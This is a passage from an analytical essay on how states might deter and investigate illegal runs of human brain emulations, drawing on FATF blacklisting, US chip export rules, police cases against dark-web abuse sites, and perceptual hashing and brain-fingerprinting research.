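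The FATF has responded by putting new emphasis on whether laws work. But for emulations, even a law on paper would help a lot. If B passed a ban that it never meant to enforce, it could no longer cite a lack of dual criminality to refuse A's request, and A might get the server's logs and perhaps the operator's extradition. Morse makes the same point about extradition for terrorist financing.

The harm to poor countries is a more serious complaint. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) finds that a country's wealth and size explain most of the variation in how well it complies, probably because a small state has to build much the same machinery as a large one. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that have ever been on the grey list. Of those on the list when it was written, only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands belonged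 to the Global North, and Bulgaria and Monaco have since been removed. Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now often have one, and for a while no foreign bank would do business with Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse attributes the wider withdrawal of correspondent banks partly to the cost of these checks and partly to other banking rules.

If small states were exempt, launderers would know where to take their money, as a defender could point out. But that is as much a reason to help those states comply as to punish them. It also does not explain why a country should keep losing money after it has reformed.

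*The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns that member states are politicising the FATF's lists. Morse notes that Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were much slower to adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing than some countries that were. The United States has the world's largest financial system, so even a small share of criminal money there adds up to a large amount. However, the FATF publishes the number of failing marks that makes a country eligible for listing, and membership does not guarantee protection, since the FATF listed Turkey and threatened to suspend it while it was a member.

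Some states, such as Iran and North Korea, do not yield. Kida and Paetzold found both on the blacklist in February 2021, and Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerks* reported the latest renewal of Iran's listing. But these two are unusual. Of the nineteen countries on the grey list in February 2021, sixteen were on neither list by November 2026. Syria and Yemen, both of which have had civil wars, were still on the grey list, and Myanmar had moved to the blacklist. The system seems to work on most governments that want access to foreign banks and can carry out the reforms.

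### A list of states that host prohibited runs

A similar system for emulations would need a standard, someone to judge whether states meet it, a list of those that don't, and consequences for being on it. The standard could be fairly short. A state would have to make prohibited runs a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which would bring them within the evidence-sharing rules of the UN cybercrime convention. It would have to give an office the power to stop a run within hours and to look after the emulated people in it. It would have to answer other states' requests for evidence and require companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power to know who their customers are.

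Evaluators could judge most of this without seeing a prohibited run, much as FATF teams can assess a banking law without catching a launderer. Judging whether the law works would be harder. The FATF can at least ask how much criminal money a country has frozen, but a lack of convictions for prohibited runs could mean either that there was no abuse or that nobody had looked. Evaluators might pose as customers who had a scan file but no proof of consent, and count how many hosting companies turned them away. These tests would not cover private servers, and listing a state for missing abuse in private homes would be unfair if no other state could detect it either.

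The procedure would be too slow to rescue anyone. At least 27 weeks pass between a FATF team's visit and the plenary, which would be more than 50 years for a captive running at 100 times normal speed. A list could protect people not yet captive, but freeing existing captives would depend on police in the host state.

The states most likely to become havens are those that have never considered a ban, and they may also be the easiest to persuade. Such a state would probably earn little from the operators it attracted and could lose a lot by being listed as a haven. Several might pass a ban just to avoid being listed.

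Others might refuse on principle. Hardly any government defends money laundering in public, but a government could sincerely believe that an emulation is no more conscious than a spreadsheet, and many philosophers would agree. Such a government could complain that richer countries were using its banks or its computers to force a theory of mind on it. Fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001, and nearly all have strong laws against it today, so pressure can spread a new offence quickly. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 had already persuaded most governments that the harm was real. A list of host states would probably have to wait until a fairly large group of countries had adopted the ban for their own reasons.

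### What could take the place of correspondent banks

Correspondent banking offers strong leverage because almost every economy needs it every day, and regulators in a few financial centres can punish the banks that provide it. The same banks could delay or refuse payments to hosting companies in states listed for sheltering abuse of emulations. This would hurt any company that sold the work of captive emulations abroad, but it would not affect an operator who pays for his own electricity and sells nothing.

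Large cloud companies could quickly stop serving customers in a listed state or close their data centres there. Like banks, they might go further than the law required if they feared a fine. But hospitals and schools use the same services, so withdrawal would mostly harm people who had nothing to do with emulations. An offshore host with its own machines might even gain customers when its foreign competitors left.

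Network operators could also cut a country's connections to the rest of the internet. This would be the crudest of these measures, and it would help some abusers, because their runs would continue and the emulated people would lose what little chance they had of getting a message out.

Advanced chips look like the best thing to withhold from a state that shelters abuse, because few companies can make them and a human emulation would probably need a great many. But a state that already owns enough chips can go on using them for years after the supply stops, whereas a bank can withdraw its service on any day. If manufacturers built chips that needed a periodic licence to keep working, exporting countries could also block renewals, though this would give buyers a good reason to look for chips without that feature.

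### The American rule on remote access

Export controls once let a company that could not import a restricted chip rent time on the same chip in another country. Chinese AI companies did this with Nvidia's processors in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

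The rule matters for emulations because it can apply even when the data centre is in a third country and the customer never touches the chip. A group of states that controlled the supply of chips could copy this design and require a licence for chip sales to data centres that are in listed states or that sell computing power to companies from listed states. Data centres would then have to decide whether such customers were worth the risk of losing their chip supply, a choice similar to the one a correspondent bank makes.

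But the American rule depends on who the customer is rather than what they compute. An abuser from any other country could rent the same machines without triggering it. So could a Chinese company that used only a little computing power, which might eventually be enough for one prohibited run at normal speed. The rule also leaves out chips that are not advanced enough to need a licence, though many of them together might run an emulation.

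*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives some evidence of how much such a restriction hurts. It cites unnamed sources at or close to the industry, who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its remote access entirely. That delay would seriously hurt a company racing its competitors. A person who wants to torment an emulation has no competitors to keep up with, and once he has enough computing power, a newer chip would only let him do more of the same.

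The rule is also part of a contest between two powers, which would make it an awkward model. If the United States said it was withholding chips from a rival to protect emulated people, many governments would suspect that it wanted to withhold them anyway. An international body with published tests would be more believable, provided it sometimes listed allies of the chip-making countries.

### States that compute for themselves

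All these measures depend on the haven needing something from abroad. A state that runs emulations in its own laboratories, on machines it already has, needs no foreign customers and receives no payments that a bank could stop. North Korea has stayed on the FATF's blacklist for years, and a government that can withstand that would hardly stop interrogating emulations because of another listing.

Such a state might still want to sell what its captives produced. If it used thousands of copied engineers to design products for export, other countries could ban the products, as some already do with goods made by forced labour. Customs officers would have trouble telling a captive emulation's design from one by an ordinary engineer or an AI system, so they would need evidence from someone inside the programme. Import bans would not help when a state interrogates emulations for passwords or confessions,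 because it would not be exporting what it obtained.

The pressure fails more completely when the sheltering state is one of those that would have to apply it. The FATF could push small countries around because its members controlled most of the world's finance, but no comparable group has that power over the members. If the United States sheltered a company that exploited emulated people, the countries that could in principle cut off the supply of chips would include allies that depend on the United States for their defence. Other states could still pass their own bans, refuse to buy the company's services and arrest its managers when they travelled. Beyond that, they would have to rely on the sheltering country's own courts, newspapers and voters, if it had all three and they were free to act.

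## How police have found concealed servers

Police can't send a request for evidence, or put pressure on a host state, until they know which state the server is in. People who share images of child abuse have tried for many years to hide their servers' locations, and police have found many of the servers anyway. These cases are the best evidence on whether the operator of a prohibited run could stay hidden, but they include only police successes, and nobody knows how many servers police have missed.

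### Hidden services and bulletproof hosts

An ordinary website has a numerical IP address, which belongs to a hosting company or an internet provider. Police can look up the company and ask who rents the machine. They can't start this way with a hidden service, a website that people can reach only through an anonymity network, usually Tor. The network passes messages through a chain of volunteers' computers called relays, each of which has only its neighbours' addresses. Visitor and server both connect through relays, so neither receives the other's IP address. Visitors instead use a string of computer-generated characters ending in ".onion" (Saris 2016, *United States v. Anzalone*, a ruling by a federal court in Massachusetts). The server still has an ordinary IP address and a physical location.

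A bulletproof host is a hosting company that promises to ignore complaints and police requests. It may not care whether customers give their real names, but police may know exactly where its machines are. HavenCo sold a fairly respectable version of this service on Sealand, but most bulletproof hosts sell to criminals and rent space in ordinary data centres. An operator can also put a hidden service on a bulletproof host, so police would have to find the machine and then deal with an uncooperative company.

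### Playpen

Steven Chase of Florida opened a hidden service called Playpen in August 2014. More than 150,000 people joined it to share images of child abuse, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise*. The FBI began investigating in September, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Kalar and Fakhoury, 2019), written on behalf of two men convicted in the case. For about three months, agents knew the site existed but not where it was hosted.

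In December 2014, Chase accidentally exposed the server's IP address. Law & Crime reports that a foreign police officer noticed and told the FBI. The address led to a hosting company in North Carolina, where agents copied the site in January 2015. They then searched email accounts and traced the hosting payments to Chase. They arrested him on 19 February, and he was later sentenced to 30 years in prison.

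Brooks explains in *United States v. Jean* that the agents controlled the site but still could not identify its users, because Tor hid their IP addresses from the server, as it had hidden the server's own address. The FBI therefore moved a copy of Playpen to a government machine in Virginia and ran it from 20 February to 4 March. With a judge's permission, it added a program called a Network Investigative Technique. When somebody logged in, this program made the user's computer send its real IP address to the FBI. Agents could then ask internet providers whose address it was and apply for warrants to search homes.

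The program collected about 9,000 addresses, roughly 7,000 of them in more than a hundred other countries, according to a court ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Says FBI's Child Porn Investigation Bordered On 'Outrageous'* (2016). The Justice Department later reported at least 350 arrests in the United States and 520 abroad. That is about one arrest for every six American addresses and one for every thirteen foreign addresses, though the comparison is rough because one person can use several addresses. Investigators also identified or rescued 55 American children and at least 186 in other countries.

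### Hacking computers in other countries

A magistrate in Virginia approved the program, but the rules at the time let her authorise searches only in her own district. According to Kalar and Fakhoury's petition, a federal appeal court found the warrant void but allowed the evidence because it found that the FBI had acted in good faith. In December 2016 the government changed the rule so that a magistrate could approve such searches in other districts.

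That settled the matter only inside the United States. Most of the computers were abroad, where an American magistrate has no authority. In *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web*, the legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour argues that such searches may violate other countries' sovereignty and could expose American officials to prosecution there. He adds that American law hardly regulates these searches, because agents need no warrant to search a computer abroad. Police can't ask a state's permission first, because they use the program to find out which state the computer is in.

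Other states seem to have tolerated the Playpen operation. The FBI shared its foreign leads through Europol, the European Union's police agency, and through its own representatives abroad, and local police used them to make hundreds of arrests. But those states had also banned images of child abuse. A state that regards an emulation as a piece of software would have less reason to tolerate foreign police hacking a computer on its territory to find one.

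### Following the payments

Welcome to Video, a site in South Korea, sold videos of child abuse for Bitcoin from 2015 to 2018. It processed at least 7,300 payments, worth about $370,000 in total, according to Axios. NewsWest 9 reports that American agents found the server by tracking such payments. Bitcoin keeps a public record of every payment, so anyone who can link one to a real person, for instance through a company that exchanges Bitcoin for ordinary money, can then trace connected payments.

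Police took the site down in March 2018 and then pursued its users. They arrested 337 people and rescued 23 children in the United States, Spain and Britain, according to DW. The operator, Jong Woo Son, was sentenced to only 18 months in prison in South Korea. The United States also charged him and wanted to extradite him, UPI (2019) reported, but a court in Seoul refused the following year. Chase received a sentence twenty times as long for a site that ran for a much shorter time. Finding a server may therefore lead to little punishment for its operator if the host state's courts treat the crime leniently.

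Kidflix was a streaming site for child sexual abuse videos that sold access tokens for cryptocurrency. About 1.8 million users logged on between April 2022 and March 2025, when German and Dutch police seized the server and its roughly 72,000 videos. The Hacker News (2025) reports that analysts identified 1,393 suspects from their payments, or about one user in 1,300, and that police had arrested 79 of them by the time they announced the operation. The Record's *CSAM platform Kidflix shut down by international operation* adds that police had protected 39 children.

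The seizure also led to new cases elsewhere. According to the Council of Europe, German police and Europol passed on information that led investigators to a suspect in Albania. Police could identify him only after internet companies there supplied customer records.

Some buyers have switched to Monero, a cryptocurrency that conceals who paid whom and how much. In 2025, Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, developed a way to trace Monero payments. The South China Morning Post's *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (2026) reported in July that police in seven countries used the results to arrest 28 men who had paid for access to several dark web forums. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Én nordmann blant 28 pågrepne i internasjonal politiaksjon* states that tracing the payments made it possible to identify the men. The method also led police to two alleged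 sellers, according to OCCRP's *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026).

The Norwegian case shows that a payment police can't trace when it is made may become traceable a few years later. Payment records last, so a buyer needs the currency to stay untraceable for as long as police are interested. However, the 28 arrests are weak evidence of how many Monero payments Kripos can trace.

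### Administrators and hosts

Boystown, a German-run forum that opened in 2019, had more than 400,000 members. German police closed it in April 2021 and arrested one of its most active members and three alleged operators, one of them in Paraguay. German public television later reported that police had identified an administrator by watching parts of the Tor network for a long time and comparing when data entered and left it. If the report is right, this is the only one of these cases in which police are known to have defeated the anonymity network itself, instead of waiting for a mistake or following money. The method took a great deal of work and depended on the suspect being online repeatedly.

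Police can also go after a company that hosts many sites, which can expose more of them than police could easily find one at a time. Eric Marques hosted hidden services from Dublin from July 2008 until his arrest in July 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dark Web Child Pornography Facilitator Sentenced to 27 Years in Prison* calls his hosting service free and anonymous. It hosted over 200 sites devoted to child abuse, according to The Record's *Freedom Hosting admin gets 27 years in prison for hosting child pornography*.

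The hosting company CyberBunker kept its servers in a former military bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. Hundreds of police officers raided the bunker in September 2019. Its thick walls did not protect the company, because it was in a country whose government had an interest in closing it. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted the operators of forming a criminal organisation but acquitted them of helping with their customers' individual crimes, because prosecutors had not shown that the operators knew about each one. A company that rented out machines for prohibited emulations might make the same defence, which would be more believable if the company could not see what its customers were computing.

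In October 2026, Dutch police seized dozens of servers in the province of Limburg from a bulletproof host, a service that promises to protect its customers. Customers had allegedly used the servers for child abuse images, phishing and cyberattacks. Police also obtained information on over 3,000 customers and began looking for them (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*). Because these hosts gather many customers in one place, a single raid can expose them all.

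If a host is in a country that won't raid it, other states can impose sanctions, which freeze any of the company's assets they can reach and bar people in their countries from doing business with it. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned two Russian hosts, Zservers in February 2025 and Media Land that November. Between those dates, the United States sanctioned a third Russian company, Aeza. Aeza then tried to continue through a new British company, Hypercore, which the United States also sanctioned.

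Sanctions can make it harder for a host to rent equipment, get internet connections and collect fees. HavenCo had trouble with these even without being sanctioned. But Aeza's response to sanctions shows how easily such a company can change its name. The sanctions mainly concerned ransomware and other attacks on businesses, which cost rich countries a great deal of money. It is uncertain whether governments would make the same effort for emulated people.

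### Whether the sites come back

Closing one site has not ended the trade. Marques's service closed in 2013, Playpen opened the next year, and Boystown followed in 2019. Kidflix had far more users than either Playpen or Boystown. The membership figures don't prove that the trade is growing, because police count accounts, members and log-ins differently and one person can have several accounts.

There is better evidence on illegal drug markets. Europol's 2026 assessment of online crime describes criminals moving quickly to new markets when old ones close as a current trend, according to *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026). But closing a market can still have effects after the trade has moved on, because it can leave police with records of who took part. In Operation TorNado, police in 14 countries arrested 354 people after investigators went after those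 who had traded on five markets that were already offline.

A site that sold access to emulated people could easily return after police shut it down if somebody had kept the scan file. Playpen was mostly a bulletin board where users posted links and passwords for files stored on other websites, so seizing its server did not remove most of the files. Police who closed a similar board for scan files would also have to find every site it linked to and everyone who had already downloaded a file.

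The more serious problem is that the sites lasted so long. Playpen ran for about seven months, Boystown for almost two years, Welcome to Video for almost three, Kidflix for more than three, and Marques's hosting service for five. Police had been investigating Kidflix since 2022. An emulated captive running at 100 times normal speed would experience almost 60 years in seven months and 500 years in five. On this record, police could punish operators and their customers and eventually stop some runs, but they would rarely rescue a fast-running captive in time.

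### An abuser with no customers

Almost everything that exposed Chase and Son came from running a service for other people. Their cases therefore give little reason to expect that police would find a man who torments one emulated person on a computer in his spare room, lets nobody else connect to it, and sells nothing. He has no website that could expose an address, no customers whose payments lead to him, and no hosting company to pay. If he works alone, he also has no fellow administrators who could be arrested and give him away.

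An operator with no customers still has to get the scan file from somewhere, and this is probably the best lead. If he bought it, police who caught the seller could trace the payment or search the seller's records, as the Dutch police are doing with the 3,000 customers in Limburg. The arrests after the drug markets closed suggest that this might work long after the sale. If he stole the file from a clinic, the clinic's records might show who had opened it. Police would lose this lead only if he made the scan himself or got the file from a friend who keeps quiet.

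He might also want an audience. Welcome to Video gave users points for uploading popular videos, which they could use to watch more. Playpen had a section called the Producer's Pen that encouraged members to make and share new material. The American investigation of Playpen led to the prosecution of 25 people for producing such material and of 51 alleged hands-on abusers. Some of these people were presumably abusing children in private homes, as the man in the spare room abuses an emulated person, and joining a site exposed them. But we can't tell from these figures how many abusers never joined one. The man would be much harder to find if he didn't want to share what he did.

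Finally, police might come to his house for another reason. *28 arrests in international strike against child sexual exploitation*, the World Border Security Congress' reproduction of Europol's statement, reports that police also found drugs and large quantities of doping substances when they searched the homes of the men who had paid in Monero. A search for drugs could likewise turn up a captive emulation, but the officers would have to realise what was on the computer and be able to open it. Under many legal systems, they might also need a second warrant to search files unrelated to drugs.

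So the police could catch some lone abusers, especially those who buy files or like to boast. The pessimist from the earlier discussion is probably right that a disciplined abuser who got his file from a trusted friend might never be caught. We don't know how many people would be that disciplined. The cases here show only that administrators with a strong interest in secrecy made mistakes while running a site for thousands of strangers, which is much harder than keeping one machine at home.

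### Keeping a seized site running

When the FBI ran Playpen for two weeks, users clicked on 67,000 different links, about 26,000 of which led directly to image files, mostly of child abuse. They also posted 13,000 new links. Vincent Anzalone, one of the men charged, asked Judge Saris to dismiss his case because of this. He argued that the FBI could have blocked access to the images and that it had attracted more visitors to the site.

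Saris refused. She accepted that large changes to the site would have warned its users, and noted that the FBI had met regularly to decide whether to continue. Agents had also read the messages on the site and acted when a child seemed to be in immediate danger. By October 2016 the investigation had identified or rescued about 49 children. More than 49,000 people a week were already visiting the site just before the FBI took over. Anzalone had cited a rise from 11,000 visitors a week to 50,000, but the lower number was an average over several months.

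Another judge, in Washington state, was much more critical. Techdirt quotes the ruling as saying that the FBI had "re-victimized hundreds of children" and used them as bait without asking them or their families. The ruling also says the FBI improved the site's technical functions, which Saris found it had not. Despite these criticisms, the judge, like Saris, allowed the prosecutions to go ahead.

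The argument for running the site depended on the abuse in most of the images being over. Each new viewer wronged the children again, but the FBI was not prolonging the abuse itself. If police seized a hidden service where customers pay to torment an emulated person, and kept it running for two weeks to identify the customers, they would be letting those customers torture her for two more weeks. If she were running at 100 times normal speed, she would experience almost four years of torture.

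The FBI's practice suggests that this would be unacceptable, since agents acted at once when they believed a child was in danger. The defence that the operation saves other victims would be stronger if the customers held captives of their own, but police would not normally let a kidnapper continue in order to catch other kidnappers.

Police might be able to rescue her and still catch the customers. They could pause the emulation, save its current state and keep the log-in page working while claiming to be doing maintenance. The FBI used a similar tactic when it disabled the Producer's Pen and an agent, posing as the administrator, posted that it would return. Saris found that message troubling because it might have encouraged people to make new material. Police could also replace the emulation with a program that imitates her replies without reproducing her brain. They would need to be confident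 that the program could not suffer, and regular customers might notice the difference. Either deception would probably last days rather than weeks, so police would identify fewer customers than the FBI did.

### Evidence that is also a victim

Investigators normally copy a seized disk bit by bit and examine the copy, so that nobody can accuse them of changing the original. They can compute a short code for each to prove that the two match. If the disk holds a scan file, this procedure makes another copy of the victim without her consent. Investigators may then make several more for the police laboratory, a second state's investigators and the defence's expert.

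A copy that nobody runs does not suffer, so making one is far less serious than continuing a run. But copying increases the risk of theft, and a police archive of seized scan files would attract thieves. American law offers a partial model in its requirement that child abuse images in a criminal case stay in the custody of the government or the court. A similar rule for scan files could require an official to record every copy and let the defence's expert examine a file only on a machine in that official's custody. It would also have to forbid anyone from starting a run just to see what a file contains.

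Police might also destroy the victim's recent memories if they unplugged the machine, because the current state of a run may exist only in its working memory. If the stored data were encrypted, they might be unable to restart her. It would be safer to pause and save the run before moving the machine, but this requires someone on the team who understands the software. She might experience more than an hour and a half for every minute they spend working out how to do it.

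A trial could also require more than a matching code. The defendant might deny that the program was an emulation, or claim that the emulated person had agreed to everything. The simplest way to find out would be to wake her and ask. She would then be a witness as well as evidence, and the court would have to give her safe surroundings and the choice not to testify. If the police had seized ten copies with different experiences, each might answer differently. At the end of the case, officials could not destroy the files as they might destroy images, because deleting any copy that was not identical to another could end somebody's life.

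Europol's Victim Identification Task Force could serve as a model for this work. It brings specialists from many countries together in The Hague, usually for about two weeks, to study images of unidentified children. They look for clues in the background, such as a product label or a school uniform, that might show where the child is. Europol also runs Stop Child Abuse – Trace an Object, a website where the public can help identify such objects. The FBI did similar work with seized material, cataloguing some 57,000 images and 400 videos from Playpen and its links, partly to compare them with databases of known images and identify victims.

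A task force for emulated people would have some advantages. Unlike a photograph, an emulated person could give her name and describe what had happened to her, if somebody woke her with care. The task force could then contact the living person whose brain was scanned, or that person's family, to find out whether anyone had consented. It would also need to find her somewhere to live, with a computer to run on and somebody to pay for it.

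She might also tell her rescuers that her captor had sent copies of her to two other men. The specialists would then have to look for those copies on machines police had not yet seized, where they might have different names and be running at different speeds.

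## Recognising a particular person's mind in a file

To look for the two missing copies, the specialists would need a test that shows whether an unknown file contains this particular woman. Police and internet companies already have such a test for photographs. They compute a short code from each picture and compare it with a list of codes for known child abuse images, so nobody has to look at every picture.

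### Lists of known images

The simplest code is a cryptographic hash, which a program computes from the exact contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. Altering a single pixel gives a picture a completely different hash, according to *Our Methodology and Data Standards* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that gets child abuse images removed from the internet. This sensitivity helps police prove that nobody has changed a seized disk, but it also makes the hash easy to evade. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format is enough, according to ICMEC's *PhotoDNA*.

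A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes. Some methods divide the picture into squares and compute a number for each, such as how bright it is compared with the average, as the British communications regulator describes in Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, belongs to this family. Its code amounts to 144 numbers between 0 and 255. To compare two codes, a and b, a program computes the distance between them:

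d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. A threshold of 150 allows a difference of about 12 in each of the 144 numbers. A higher threshold catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures.

The lists are now very large. NCMEC, the main American clearing house, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies (*2025 CyberTipline Report*). By the end of that year it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The IWF's list had 3.2 million hashes, about a tenth of them added during the year, and 54 members subscribed to it (*All-time hash data*). Images of one child have appeared 1.4 million times over 20 years in the files sent to NCMEC, so recognising repeats saves a lot of work.

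But a hash list can only be used to find files that somebody has already seen. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash, and a picture that an abuser took yesterday won't match any hash on the list.

The codes also make mistakes. The European Commission has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly flags at most one picture in 50 billion, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found no explanation of where that number came from. They tested PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, since they had no access to abuse images. At a threshold of 150, it wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the true duplicates. Raising the threshold to 175 reduced the missed duplicates to 17.8% but increased the wrong matches to 32 pairs.

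One wrong pair among 200,000 pictures is a very low error rate, because that many pictures make about 20 billion pairs. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pictures, so a picture in a larger collection is more likely to have a wrong match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 100 million, 0.51% of the pictures would wrongly match another one at the stricter threshold, and 16.1% at the looser one. Celebrity portraits look rather alike, so the rates for other pictures may be lower.

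### Identifying people by their brain activity

A similar code for minds would have to capture a feature of the brain that differs between people and changes little over time. In 2015 the neuroscientist Emily Finn and her colleagues at Yale published a method they compared to fingerprinting. It uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity. Finn describes the experiment in PsyPost's *Brain activity is as unique — and identifying — as a fingerprint* (2015).

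The team used brain scans of 126 people, each scanned twice at rest and four times during tasks such as solving maths problems or looking at emotional faces. They divided each brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave a profile of 35,778 numbers for each scan. They then compared a person's profile from one session with all 126 profiles from another and picked the closest. This identified the right person between 64% and 99% of the time, depending on the sessions, whereas guessing would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. A review by Preti, Van De Ville and Amico (2025) gives somewhat different figures for the same study: over 90% for scans at rest and 54 to 87% for scans during tasks.

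Waller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the replicability, specificity, and generalizability of connectome fingerprints*, repeated the test on 900 people and again got high accuracy. They got lower accuracy with 84 people who had scans of ordinary quality, and suspected that people's profiles were too similar for reliable identification. Finn's group replied in *Considering factors affecting the connectome-based identification process* (Horien, Noble and colleagues, 2018). Their evidence suggested that scan length and head movement mattered, rather than the type of scan. Among people who kept still, accuracy rose from 25% with one minute of data to 91% with the full recording, while for people who moved more it reached 85%. But both groups expected accuracy to fall as the number of people grew, which matters more for a register of protected minds.

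In *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) identified people from as few as 40 of 64,620 connections, and no particular connections were essential. *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults* reports similar accuracy whether the scans were taken on the same day or a year and a half apart. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* extends the method to 483 people aged 18 to 89, although this is no evidence that a person's scan at 20 would match their scan at 70.

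The profile also depends on the brain's state. Preti and colleagues report that the drug psilocybin makes people's profiles more distinctive and general anaesthesia makes them less so. In 2026, *Spine-prints* applied the idea to the spinal cord. It lists scan length, the time between scans, illness and mental activity among the factors that affect how accurately brain profiles identify people.

Nearly all these experiments are easier than the task investigators would face. The researchers know that the right person is in the group, so the closest profile is usually a good answer. A seized file might contain somebody who isn't in the register, and the closest entry would then be the wrong person. *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults* criticises most earlier methods for assuming that a match exists and for ignoring false positives. According to *Connectome brain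 fingerprinting* (2025), many studies that use the word "fingerprinting" now measure how much a person differs from others rather than identify the person.

### From brain regions to synapses

An fMRI profile shows how a few hundred brain regions behave together over several minutes. A scan file would describe individual neurons and synapses, and it has no activity to measure until someone runs it. To get an activity profile, investigators would have to start the emulated person, possibly against her will. It would be much better to compute a code from the stored wiring. Preti and colleagues report that maps of the brain's large nerve bundles are more stable over time than patterns of activity, which is some encouragement for this approach.

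Nobody has tested a code based on a person's synapses, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain in that detail. Testers would need two maps of the same person to see whether the codes matched, and present methods destroy the brain during the first scan. They might have to wait for the first emulations, run them for a while, and compare the saved states with the original files.

In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and the computer scientist Hany Farid agreed that PhotoDNA should take under two milliseconds per picture, wrongly flag no more than one in 50 billion, catch at least 99% of known images, and reveal nothing recognisable about them. A program for recognising minds could not meet the time limit, since reading a 100-terabyte scan file at one gigabyte per second takes 28 hours. The other three requirements have counterparts for minds, and there is one new requirement.

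Unlike a code for a stored photograph, a code for an emulated person must still match after she has learned new things. She forms memories, and presumably her synapses change as she does. If police found her after 90 days at 100 times normal speed, she would have almost 25 years of experience that the original lacked, some of it traumatic. The code should therefore depend on features that change slowly, but nobody knows which features of a human brain's wiring those are. The file the operator started from would be easier to recognise because it doesn't learn, and if he never altered it, even a cryptographic hash would be enough.

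The code must also still match after the file's format changes. An operator could compress the file, store the strength of each synapse less precisely, or list the neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons would change nearly every byte without changing the emulated person. PhotoDNA works on pictures, where the top left corner stays in the same place, but a program that reads a disguised scan file would first have to work out which neurons belong to which part of the brain.

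Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that people who know how a perceptual hash works can easily alter a picture so that it no longer matches. Someone who knew how the code for minds worked could do the same to a scan file. They might add neurons that do nothing, which would be harmless, or rewire parts of the victim's brain until the file no longer matched. A badly designed code could therefore give captors a reason to damage their victims' minds to avoid detection.

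Different people must get clearly different codes. This may be the easiest requirement to meet, because each brain has at least 100 trillion synapses that can differ from another's. False matches would come mainly from compressing that detail into a short code and then allowing for years of change in the mind.

A program should be able to compute the code without exposing the mind. It could run on the machine that holds the file and send out only the code, so inspectors would not have to make another copy. Without the key, the program could not compute a useful code from an encrypted file.

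### One file against eight billion people

Suppose that someone solves all these problems and the code wrongly matches two different people only once in a billion comparisons. That is an invented figure, but it is far better than anyone has shown for brain scans. Suppose also that everyone alive has registered. Investigators then compare one seized file with the whole register:

expected false matches = people registered × false-match rate = 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

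Investigators get about eight wrong names for each file, whether or not the person in it is registered. If she is registered and the code recognises her, they also get her name. Only about one file in 3,000 would produce no false match. To reduce false matches to one per thousand files, the code would have to make no more than one such error in eight trillion comparisons.

The same code would work very well for a smaller job. The specialists looking for the two missing copies know who they are looking for, so they compare each file with only one template, the stored code that a file has to match, and the chance of a false match is one in a billion per file. With a register of 10,000 people whose scan files are known to be missing, about one file in 100,000 would produce a false match. The calculation therefore counts against putting everyone in the register much more than against using the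 code.

Investigators would also have to sort true matches from false ones. When the files are pictures, people can check the matches by looking. Facebook's owner, Meta, reported that 0.12% of its matches in 2024 were still wrong after appeals, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that getting the rate that low takes a lot of human checking. But nobody can tell who is in a scan file by looking at it. If the original file still exists, investigators could compare the two in full, which should settle the matter. They could also compute a second code from different features of the brain. If the two codes' errors were independent, practically none of the eight false matches would remain, but codes taken from the same brain might well falsely match the same people. As a last resort, investigators could wake the emulated person and ask her name.

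A correct match identifies the person but doesn't show whether anyone has committed a crime. A woman who had agreed to several runs of her emulation would match the register every time a company checked its machines. The register would therefore need a link to her record of consent, and somebody would have to keep that record up to date.

### What the register would hold

A register can protect only people whose templates it contains, so someone has to collect the templates. If the code were based on synapses, the first people in the register would be those whose brains had already been scanned after death.

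Living people could offer an MRI scan instead. Investigators would then compute, from the wiring in a seized file, roughly what an MRI scan of that brain would have shown. *Quantifying Differences and Similarities in Whole-Brain White Matter Architecture* suggests how well this might work. It identified people from profiles of their brain's nerve fibres, using four sets of scans, and made no mistakes in 17,398 trials. It also used a statistical model to estimate how often a stranger's scan would be closer to a person's new scan than that person's own earlier one. The rate was about one to four in a million for scans taken close together, and about five in a thousand for scans taken six months to a year apart. Among eight billion people, a rate of one in a million would mean that about 8,000 strangers matched better than the right person, and five in a thousand would mean about 40 million.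 An MRI register of the whole world would therefore be useless, even without the added difficulty of comparing real scans with ones computed from a file. A register with a few hundred members might work if they renewed their scans often.

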